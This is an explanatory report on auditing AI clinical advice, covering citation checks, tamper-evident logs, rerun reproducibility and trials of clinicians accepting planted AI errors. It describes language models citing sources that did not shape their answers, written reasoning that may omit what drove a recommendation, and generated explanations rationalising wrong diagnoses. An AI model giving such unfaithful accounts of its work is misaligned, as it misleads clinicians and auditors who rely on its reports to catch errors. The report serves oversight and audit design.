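Wu's team built a program, SourceCheckup, to test this. A language model writes a question from a medical web page, and the model under test answers it with sources. SourceCheckup then splits the answer into single statements. For example, a sentence giving one percentage for men and another for women becomes two statements. The program downloads every source and uses GPT-4 to judge whether each source supports each statement. A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if the reference beside it does not.

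These are the 2024 results:

| Model | Statements supported | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 14% | 8% |

GPT-4 could be an unreliable judge, but the team checked its judgments against those of three doctors on 284 pairs of statements and sources. Its judgments matched the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that the program had marked as unsupported in the answers from GPT-4 with web search, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

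Part of GPT-4's shortfall is easy to notice, because with web search it gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, although the prompt had asked for them. If those answers count as unsupported, roughly two-thirds of the answers with sources were fully supported. The other third are more dangerous than the answers without sources, because they look just like the fully supported ones.

Results also depended heavily on the question. Nearly 80% of the answers from GPT-4 with web search were fully supported when the question came from a Mayo Clinic page written for patients, compared with about 30% when it was based on a post to a Reddit medical forum. One page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions were open-ended and needed several sources. A question about a breathless man with a recent knee replacement is probably closer to the Reddit kind.

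*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, covers seven models and 800 questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one. Some sources contradicted the sentence they were meant to support.

SourceCheckup measures whether a reader could confirm a statement from the sources provided, which is what an auditor needs. An unsupported statement may still be true, so a low score does not mean that 30% of the medical advice was wrong. A high score does not show that the advice was good either, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a system could score perfectly by copying sentences from its sources.

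Developers could run a check like this before the doctor sees the answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that existing methods do not trace and correct each claim in a long answer, and tests a way to do so. This approach is sensible as long as the screen shows the doctor the supporting passage and not just a green tick.

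### Did the source shape the answer?

A model that cites sources may write an answer from memory and then look for a document to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. For example, someone might ask a model for the capital of Germany and give it two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. The model can answer from its training, so it may write "Berlin" and then cite whichever document it finds containing that word.

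They call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. SourceCheckup tests only whether the document supports the statement.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for references that fit it. Those citations cannot be faithful, because the references had no influence on the answer. The ChatGPT study on testicular cancer obtained its references this way, by asking for them in a follow-up prompt. Other systems retrieve documents first and write the citations along with the answer, which makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them.

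Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They asked it general-knowledge questions and noted the short phrases it cited sources for, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the largest penguin. They then added each phrase to the end of another document and asked again. Adding those two words to a document doesn't make it evidence about the largest penguin, so a model that then cites it is probably just matching words.

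| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that it had not cited before | 57% |
| A document that it had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which overstates the result. The 57% is the share of doctored documents that the model cited when it repeated the original phrase, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The relevant documents were also about the right subject, so citing one was less absurd than citing a random document. The test shows that the model sometimes picks its references by matching words, but it doesn't show where the model's answer came from. The authors acknowledge that they tested one model on one set of questions and that the insertion itself might have changed how the model worked.

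A vendor could run a more direct test by editing the source. For the apixaban patient at her original weight of 58 kg, it could change the weight cutoff in the retrieved copy of the label from 60 kg to 50 kg. She would then meet only one criterion, so a system that relies on the retrieved label should switch to 5 mg. If it still recommends 2.5 mg and cites the altered label, the citation doesn't support the dose, which came from somewhere else, possibly the referral note or the model's memory of the real label. The vendor would need to delete the note to find out which.

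The result matters most for open questions, where the references seem to show that the system weighed the literature. Finding three good papers about pneumonia afterwards could make the triage nurse's guess look like a conclusion the system reached independently.

### What doctors use now

OpenEvidence is one of the best-known products. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) claims that doctors in a Stanford-Harvard study who could consult any AI tool chose it more often than all other external chatbots combined, which is a measure of its popularity. According to Contrary Research, which writes for investors, the service drew on 35 million peer-reviewed publications as of February 2025, and each answer includes direct citations to the research. A reference to an article is less useful than a link to a passage, because the doctor still has to find the relevant sentence and may not have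 a subscription to the journal.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a preprint that reviews 11 early evaluations, reports that the service avoided fabricated citations. It did best on structured questions that a guideline covers, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. One would expect this from a system that looks up published answers, but its references may therefore be least helpful in complex cases, where doctors most need help.

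UpToDate, a reference work for doctors that long predates language models, now has an assistant called Expert AI. The publisher, Wolters Kluwer, restricts the assistant to UpToDate articles, which medical authors and editors write and revise. A closed collection is easier to audit than the open web because the publisher controls which version is live on a given day. However, the cited passage is usually an editor's summary of the evidence, so a doctor who wants to see the trial itself has to follow a second reference.

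The large AI laboratories also sell to clinicians. Vera Health's *Is ChatGPT Safe for Doctors?* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a plan for verified US health professionals that adds citations. Vera Health sells a competing product, so a hospital should confirm the details with OpenAI.

Whether the specialised products give better answers than general-purpose models is in dispute. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that the general-purpose models did better. After the journal version appeared in June 2026, JMIR reported that OpenEvidence had accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company claimed that they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Adam Rodman,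 a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and did not take part in the study, told JMIR that it had limitations but was in line with much of the evaluation literature. An auditor could not tell from scores for answers whether the references support those answers.

Independent evaluations of these products have concentrated on whether answers are accurate and references are real. There is little public evidence on the features that matter most for an audit: whether a product links to the exact passage, compares a patient's data with each criterion in a guideline, and lets the hospital export the search and the retrieved passages along with the answer. The comparison with guideline criteria is close to what FDA's Criterion 4 requires of unregulated software.

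A hospital can learn a lot about an assistant in an afternoon by testing it with an invented patient. It could enter the apixaban case at 58 kg and again at 63 kg, and see whether the dose changes and whether the screen shows her age, weight and creatinine next to the label's cutoffs. It could time how long a doctor takes to follow the link and find the sentence that states the rule. It could then ask the vendor for a complete record of what the system searched for and found.

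### A design with a log behind it

The framework by Alu and Oluwadare draws on a collection of vetted guidelines and papers, each tagged with its authors, date, version and strength of evidence. The system logs each source the curators add or replace, so that an auditor can see what the collection contained on the day of a recommendation. It uses only passages that score above a relevance threshold, and a second program, called a critic, checks whether the cited text supports the answer before the doctor sees it. The doctor gets a short recommendation with a few main references and can open further layers for more detail.

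In the background, the system would log the time, the user, the question, the patient data accessed, the retrieved documents, an "inference chain" and the answer. This is much more than a list of references, and an investigator could use it to see that the system had retrieved the apixaban label and accessed the referral note.

But the sample entry has no field for the model's version or settings, so the investigator could not be sure of rerunning the same system. It also stores the patient data only as hashes, short codes calculated from the data. The investigator could use a hash to check whether a chart produced later matches the one the system read, but could not recover the chart from it. The hospital would therefore have to keep a separate snapshot of the inputs.

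The inference chain is the weakest part. It would list the sentences used to support each claim and any intermediate reasoning, which Alu and Oluwadare expect to show an auditor exactly how the system combined the facts. But if the language model writes the chain, it may omit whatever determined the answer, as other written reasoning can. The critic does not solve this problem, because it checks whether the source supports the recommendation, not whether the source influenced it. Instructing the model to use only retrieved sources would not solve it either, because the instruction cannot erase what the model learned in training.

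The paper's worked example shows how an answer can cite the right source and still misreport it. A doctor asks about fluids for a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The system retrieves the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline and recommends 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, which it labels a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The guideline gives that volume but rates the recommendation as weak, having downgraded it from strong in the previous edition. The example was written by hand, so it isn't a software failure. Still, a doctor who clicked the link would find the right guideline and volume, and could easily miss that the recommendation's strength was misstated.

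No prototype exists, so nobody knows how often the critic would catch such a mistake. Alu and Oluwadare propose to test citation accuracy on exam questions, with and without the checking step, and then to compare the framework with an ordinary citing assistant in a study of 50 to 60 clinicians. Those are good tests, but they should add one that edits or removes the cited source, because none of the planned measures would show whether the source had shaped the answer.

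### What the references leave out

A good link lets a doctor confirm in seconds, without trusting the model, that a drug's label sets a cutoff of 60 kg or that a trial enrolled only patients under 75. But deciding what to do for a patient takes more than true facts.

The clinician cannot see why the assistant chose these sources. It may have picked a guideline because that guideline was the most authoritative, or because the wording resembled the question. Guidelines may also disagree, as the diabetes guidelines that Xie and Du compared often did. If the assistant retrieves only one of two conflicting guidelines, its answer will be well referenced but show no sign of the conflict.

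Omissions are even harder to notice. Suppose the breathless man's doctor asks an assistant about him, and it turns her question into a search for "fever, cough, patch at base of lung", leaving out his knee replacement. The search returns papers on pneumonia, and the assistant writes six accurate sentences with six sound references. The answer would get a perfect score on SourceCheckup, but it doesn't mention a blood clot because the system never searched for one. A saved copy of the search query would expose the mistake, and is one of the cheapest and most useful records a vendor could keep. The vendor should also save passages the system retrieved but did not cite, since they may include evidence against its answer.

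Finally, published sources don't contain this patient's data. The label can support the sentence "patients who meet two of three criteria should take 2.5 mg", but only her chart can show whether she meets them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, similarly asks whether a source suits the user's situation, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim. If she weighs 63 kg, the apixaban system could quote the label word for word, link to the exact line, and still recommend the wrong dose. To make that error visible, the system would have to cite the chart as carefully as the label, showing "weight 63 kg" and its date beside "60 kg or less".

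The table assumes that the vendor shows an answer with linked references and saves that screen, but keeps no log of the search.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneity | Possible | The vendor can save the references with the answer, though the system may have found them after writing it |
| Integrity | Not supplied | Someone can edit the saved screen, and the linked pages can change |
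| Recorded inputs | Partial | The references identify the cited sources, but not the search query, the uncited passages or the chart |
| Recorded versions | Partial | A reference may give the edition of a guideline, but not the version of the model or the collection |
| Support for each step | Varies | A reader can check each general fact, but some lack support and few links cover the patient's own data |
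| Faithfulness | Not established | A source can support a sentence without having influenced it |
| Independent verification | Good for published facts | Anyone with access to the sources can check them, but only the vendor can show what the search missed |
| Usability in the time available | Varies | One link to a passage takes seconds to check, while 33 references to whole articles do not get read |

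## Can the record be fixed at the time and protected from later change?

Once a vendor saves a rule trace, a heat map or a language model's written reasoning, an administrator can edit the file. A hospital can make such edits detectable fairly cheaply, whatever kind of system produced the recommendation. Keeping a language model available to rerun years later is harder.

### What to save

The system should save its part of the record before the doctor responds, then add her response. HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, is drafting *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to recording AI's role in health data. The last column shows whether the draft has a place for each item.

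| Item | In the apixaban case | Place in HL7's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | The chart text the model received, including the referral note and both weights | Yes, as links to the data or within a saved prompt |
| Missing fields | A creatinine that the system looked for and did not find | Only by inference, from what the record does not list |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model and the vendor's standing instructions | Yes |
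| Retrieved documents | The edition of the drug label, and the search that found it | Yes for the label; no named field for the search |
| Sampling settings | The settings that control randomness | No named field |
| Output | "2.5 mg twice daily" and the reasons given | Yes, if the system saves it as health data |
| Screen | What the doctor could see without clicking | No named field |
| Clinician's action | Accepted, changed or rejected, and when | Partly; it can name a human reviewer |

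The record needs a separate entry for what the screen showed, because software can produce a warning that the doctor never sees. If the apixaban system flagged the two conflicting weights but hid the warning behind a "more" link, someone reading only the saved output could wrongly conclude that the doctor had seen it.

### What the health-record standards provide

FHIR has two relevant kinds of record. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines an AuditEvent as a record of who did what, to which data and when. AuditEvents grew out of security logs, and their main readers are administrators, who might use them to find an employee looking at a neighbour's chart. A Provenance record describes how a piece of data came to exist. For the apixaban patient, an AuditEvent could show that the system read her chart at 10:41, and a Provenance record could link the resulting prescription to the model, the prompt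 and her weight.

HL7's *Resource Provenance*, a draft for the next release of FHIR, leaves some gaps. A link must identify the data unambiguously, but the link does not have to work later. A digital signature and the time of recording are both optional, although release 4 required the time.

The AI guide requires software to label any data that AI has influenced, but makes Provenance optional. The label alone doesn't identify the model or what it did. A Provenance record also needs a target, so a rejected recommendation gets a record only if the vendor chooses to record the recommendation itself. HL7 Austria's *Resource Profile* (2026) is an early draft of an AuditEvent for the running of an AI system.

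IHE publishes profiles for using health-data standards together. It prefers the minimal pattern in its *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, which stores identifiers and search queries but never the results, the most useful item. Someone who needs the results is supposed to run the search again and adjust for the date. The log would therefore show that the apixaban system searched for the latest weight, but not that it received 58 kg. An investigator could recover that weight only if the hospital's record system had kept the old value and its dates.

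IHE also has a fuller pattern that may include results, but it advises deleting them regularly because they become less useful with age. Regular deletion makes sense when the goal is to catch staff who snoop, but a lawsuit may depend on a result from years earlier. A hospital could instead keep the snapshot in separate storage, protected like the chart, and log only its hash, a short code calculated from the snapshot.

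### Detecting a changed entry

Changing one character of a file gives a completely different code, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. In a hash chain, each log entry's code also depends on the code before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is entry number i, h_{i−1} is the previous code, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h₀.

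Suppose the system recommended 2.5 mg for a patient who weighed 63 kg, and she later had a stroke. A vendor employee then changed the logged weight to 58 kg to make the dose look right. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original code | Altered text | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41, weight 63 kg | 7c1e | 10:41, weight 58 kg | e85b |
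| 2 | 10:42, recommended 2.5 mg | a930 | Same | 1d47 |
| 3 | 10:43, doctor accepted | 4fd2 | Same | 90c6 |

An auditor recalculates the first code and gets e85b, but the log contains 7c1e, so she knows something has changed. A careful employee would replace all three codes with recalculated ones, and the log would then look consistent. The auditor can catch this only if someone outside the company holds the original last code, 4fd2.

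A trusted timestamp solves this problem. The vendor sends the latest code to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority never sees the patient's data, but its signature shows that the log existed in that form by that time. The vendor should request a timestamp every few minutes, because with only one at the end of each day, an employee could rewrite the day's entries before they are timestamped.

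Alu and Oluwadare instead propose putting the codes on a ledger shared among approved institutions and keeping the patient data in ordinary hospital storage. This would also work, but a signed timestamp gives much of the same protection with less to maintain.

Hash codes cannot restore the original text, so the hospital also needs a copy that the vendor's administrators cannot reach. Hashing also doesn't hide short values, because anyone could hash every weight from 30 to 200 kg and see which code matched. The software should therefore attach a long random number to each value before hashing it.

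#### What a chain cannot detect

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it is false. If the apixaban system logged the patient's age, weight and creatinine but not the referral note, the chain would preserve a misleading list of inputs. The chain also cannot reveal answers that the software never logged, such as the four 5 mg answers that a user discarded before getting 2.5 mg.

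A second log can expose some of these omissions, but only if the vendor does not control both logs. IHE has both the requesting program and the supplying program record an exchange of data, because this makes failures easier to detect. The hospital's record system could log the chart it sent to the apixaban system and each answer it received. An investigator could then see that the vendor's log was missing four answers and that the chart included a referral note.

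### Why a rerun can give a different answer

An investigator has to rerun the same model on the saved chart to test whether the referral note determined the dose. A language model may give a different answer each time it is run on the same chart, whereas a rule engine should always give the same one.

The most familiar reason is sampling, in which the software picks each fragment of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely fragment, so in theory the answer is the same every time.

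Running a model again on the same input often doesn't give the same output, because computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and batch size affects how they split up these sums. If "2.5" and "5" are almost equally likely when the model writes a patient's dose, the dose it gives could depend on how busy the server is.

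In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers gave a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

#### Repeated medical questions

A clinical model's recommendation can change when it is given the same query again. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* asked four models for treatment recommendations in 107 cases involving the liver, pancreas or bile ducts, and repeated each query three times. On average, 12.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's repeat answers differed from its first answer, and 30.2% of GPT-4o's did. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for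 clinical decision support*, which used invented kidney patients, Grok gave the same answer to three identical queries in 89% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 60%.

Lowering the temperature may not help much. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* ran a GPT model five times on each of 400 cases. The model's answers were inconsistent in 16.5% of cases at a temperature of 0.1 and in 15.5% at 0. A Gemini model was inconsistent in about 1% of cases at either setting, so the choice of model mattered far more than the temperature.

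#### Making reruns exact

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change made the model slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models.

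The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed an exactly repeatable answer, the whole server's output fell by 56%. They suggest this may be why people use the method mostly for debugging and verification. Their alternative generates text the fast way, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks, and redoes any part that differs. Only requests that need repeatable answers require the extra work, which would suit a hospital sharing a server with other customers.

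*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the normal calculations but fills every batch to the same size while the model writes its answer. In one test, a step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the Thinking Machines approach and 32.6 with CoRun. Repeatable answers are therefore becoming practical, but the guarantee holds only for the same model, settings, hardware and software. A hospital that replaces its processors in 2028 may be unable to reproduce an answer from 2026 exactly.

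Greater numerical precision would make a model's outputs more consistent when the hardware changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which take more memory and computation.

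An auditor can often check a log without an exact match by running the saved case many times. Suppose the log shows 2.5 mg but 100 reruns all give 5 mg. The setup she is testing then probably gives 2.5 mg in fewer than about 3% of runs, so she should suspect that the saved inputs or model version are wrong. If 30 of the reruns give 2.5 mg, the log is credible, but the patient's dose was partly a matter of chance.

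### When the provider retires the model

None of this helps if the model is no longer available. A provider may also change a hosted model without changing its name, so a vendor should request a fixed version where one is available, though even fixed versions do not stay available forever. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* reports a check of whether a small change in temperature affected its results. The fixed versions of Claude used in the study were no longer available by then, so the check covered only the other eight model set-ups.

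The hospital therefore needs a contract that keeps the old version available to investigators, or an open-weight model that it can store itself. The model in the Feynman test has 235 billion parameters, which take about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. The hospital needs only one copy per version, however many patients it treats, but it must also keep the software and hardware needed to run it.

If it can do neither, it should test the model before the provider retires it. The vendor could rerun a sample of recommendations each week with old doses and other people's opinions deleted, and save the results. These tests would not cover every patient, but they might reveal the problem with referral notes.

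### Proving which model produced the answer

A log entry that names the model is only the vendor's claim. The vendor might have used a cheaper model or logged the wrong version by mistake. Someone with the same model can check the entry by rerunning the model and comparing the results. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a single exact comparison is enough when the hardware and software match, but a check across different systems must allow for harmless numerical differences.

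A cryptographic proof of inference lets an outsider check that a particular model produced an answer, without rerunning the model or seeing its parameters. The vendor first publishes a code that commits it to one set of parameters. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those parameters produced that output from that input. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could produce such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, and that the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. Methods have probably improved since, but a delay of minutes would rule out proving each answer before a doctor sees it. A vendor could still produce proofs afterwards, for disputed cases or a random sample.

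For the apixaban patient, the proof would establish that the stated model received her chart and returned 2.5 mg, but not whether the model applied the label's rule or copied the dose from the referral note.

### Recording AI use in practice

Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) reports one live use of HL7's draft guide, in two German outpatient practices with about ten doctors. The software transcribes speech, masks the patient's identity, and uses a language model to suggest entries for the patient's record. When the doctor approves an entry, the software saves it with a Provenance record. The developer, Malte Sussdorff, said adding this took about an hour to prepare with an AI agent and a day to implement.

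That is one developer's account of a small rollout of software that writes records rather than recommending treatment. Still, it suggests that programming is not the main obstacle. Sussdorff's team also keeps a separate record for the speech-to-text step, so an investigator can tell whether a mistake came from the transcription or from the language model's reading of it. HL7's draft guide does not yet cover such chains of models.

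Storing text should be affordable. If a hospital's software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and saves a chart snapshot averaging 300 kilobytes with each one, the snapshots take up about 110 gigabytes a year. Scans are much larger, so the hospital should store each one once and refer to it by its hash.

Privacy is a bigger problem because the snapshots amount to a second set of medical records. The hospital should restrict access to them and log every time someone opens one. When it no longer needs a snapshot, it can delete the text and the random numbers but keep the codes, which leaves the chain intact without revealing the patient's data.

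The record may also help the other side in court. US courts have ordered hospitals to hand over audit trails in malpractice cases, and a full record of the apixaban recommendation might show that the doctor accepted it four seconds after the correct weight appeared on her screen. A hospital's lawyers might therefore prefer to keep less, but without the record the hospital could not show that the vendor's software had given the doctor a false reason for the dose. Before anyone makes a claim, the hospital should decide how long to keep these records, because deleting them afterwards could lead to penalties.

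## Do clinicians catch errors when they are shown the reasoning?

A doctor who sees a weight of "63 kg" beside the criterion "60 kg or less" has enough information to reject the apixaban dose, but she may still accept it. In most experiments so far, clinicians who saw an explanation accepted wrong advice about as often as those who saw only the advice. But most of those explanations did little to make the advice quicker to check, so explanations that make checking quicker might still help.

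A study can measure whether clinicians catch errors only if it includes errors, and many studies don't. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, and Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, in *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, tested whether explanations increased trust in a correct suggestion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports increases in trust and confidence. A clinician who accepted all of the AI's advice would do very well on measures like these.

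### Heat maps beside a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to have caused each patient's condition. They assessed two cases without the model and six with its predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

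Without the model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped a little or done slight harm. They almost certainly did not undo the whole loss, even though the clinicians had the X-rays and test results and could have reached the diagnosis without the model.

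Other work on images has had similar results, but much of it is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

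Doctors may not look at an explanation when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward where software recommended doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The doctors looked at unsafe recommendations for longer than safe ones, but they did not spend more time on the explanations. The time they spent looking at the explanations also had little relation to how useful they said the explanations were.

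### Planted errors in language-model advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT. The doctors had already trained in using AI and could ignore its advice. One group received error-free suggestions for six cases, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice contained errors.

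If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 23 points on the other three. AI-Rx presents the gap as the effect of using AI, but both groups had access to AI. The trial compares good advice with bad, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. It also did not compare advice with and without reasons. Training and the freedom to reject the advice were not enough to protect these doctors from faulty advice.

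The same team then designed a trial to test the effect of stating uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 72 doctors assess six cases and half of the AI recommendations contain serious planted errors. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, one group first sees how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, then sees a coloured confidence signal beside each recommendation, such as red for low confidence.

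A colour takes a second to read, much less time than a paragraph, but it can help only if red appears more often beside wrong answers than beside right ones. If the apixaban system assigns high confidence to an incorrect dose of 2.5 mg for a 63 kg patient, a green signal would make the error harder to catch.

### Does the form of the account matter?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for advice from GPT-4. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the others each received the advice in one of the three formats. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

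| Form of advice | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over control group | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 209 words | 65% for first choice | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

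The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice just as often as those who saw little more than the answer (last column). This result doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

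The higher accuracy has other likely causes. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps, and radiologists who saw those steps were slightly more willing to follow it when it was right. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the steps had no significant effect, although dropping cases makes an effect harder to detect. Another analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, still favoured the step-by-step format. But it combined right and wrong advice, so greater acceptance of right answers could explain the result.

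The radiologists also did not seem to examine the steps closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases with a correct explanation and 94.0% with an incorrect one. The cases differed, so the small gap means little, but radiologists who read the steps carefully should have been more hesitant when the explanation was incorrect.

The result for the list of five diagnoses is surprising, because doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list seems complete to readers. If so, a list for the breathless man that omitted a blood clot could be more dangerous than the single answer "pneumonia". However, the difference between formats may partly reflect the cases, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format.

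The trial also did not test explanations that give the evidence for and against each diagnosis. GPT-4 gave a reason for each of its five suggestions but was not asked to argue against them. No group received cited passages, so the trial did not test that format either.

### Lay readers and doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports a larger comparison. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Each person saw its predictions in one of four forms. The table shows how participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points.

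| What the lay readers saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, this format gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. On these figures, it would do better on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Someone choosing a format by average accuracy alone would therefore pick the one with which people caught the fewest errors.

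A separate language model wrote the explanations to fit the predictions. When the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation gave a plausible reason for the wrong answer, which was that the two halves of the mole did not match. The written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they made people more confident in wrong answers.

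#### Were the doctors more resistant?

The team also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in each of 12 photographs. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them.

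That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had very few correct answers that the software could lead them to change. The lay readers had started at about 70% accuracy on a question with two possible answers. Jabbour's clinicians also started at about 70%, and the biased model did reduce their accuracy.

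A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because they did the same task as the doctors. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. Even this measure is rough. A doctor with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the software completely would still have about a 78% chance of missing two images that the AI got wrong, and if she missed both, she would count as deferential.

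Written explanations did have one benefit for doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). The benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. This could matter in practice even if doctors' first answers are no better, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or refer the patient.

#### Committing to an answer first

Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. With 153 doctors spread over eight groups, that is a difference of about four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

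Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. This would give the breathless man's doctor a chance to think of a clot before she saw the suggestion of pneumonia. But once she had committed to a diagnosis, she might dismiss good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference when they saw them afterwards.

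### Some evidence in favour of explanations

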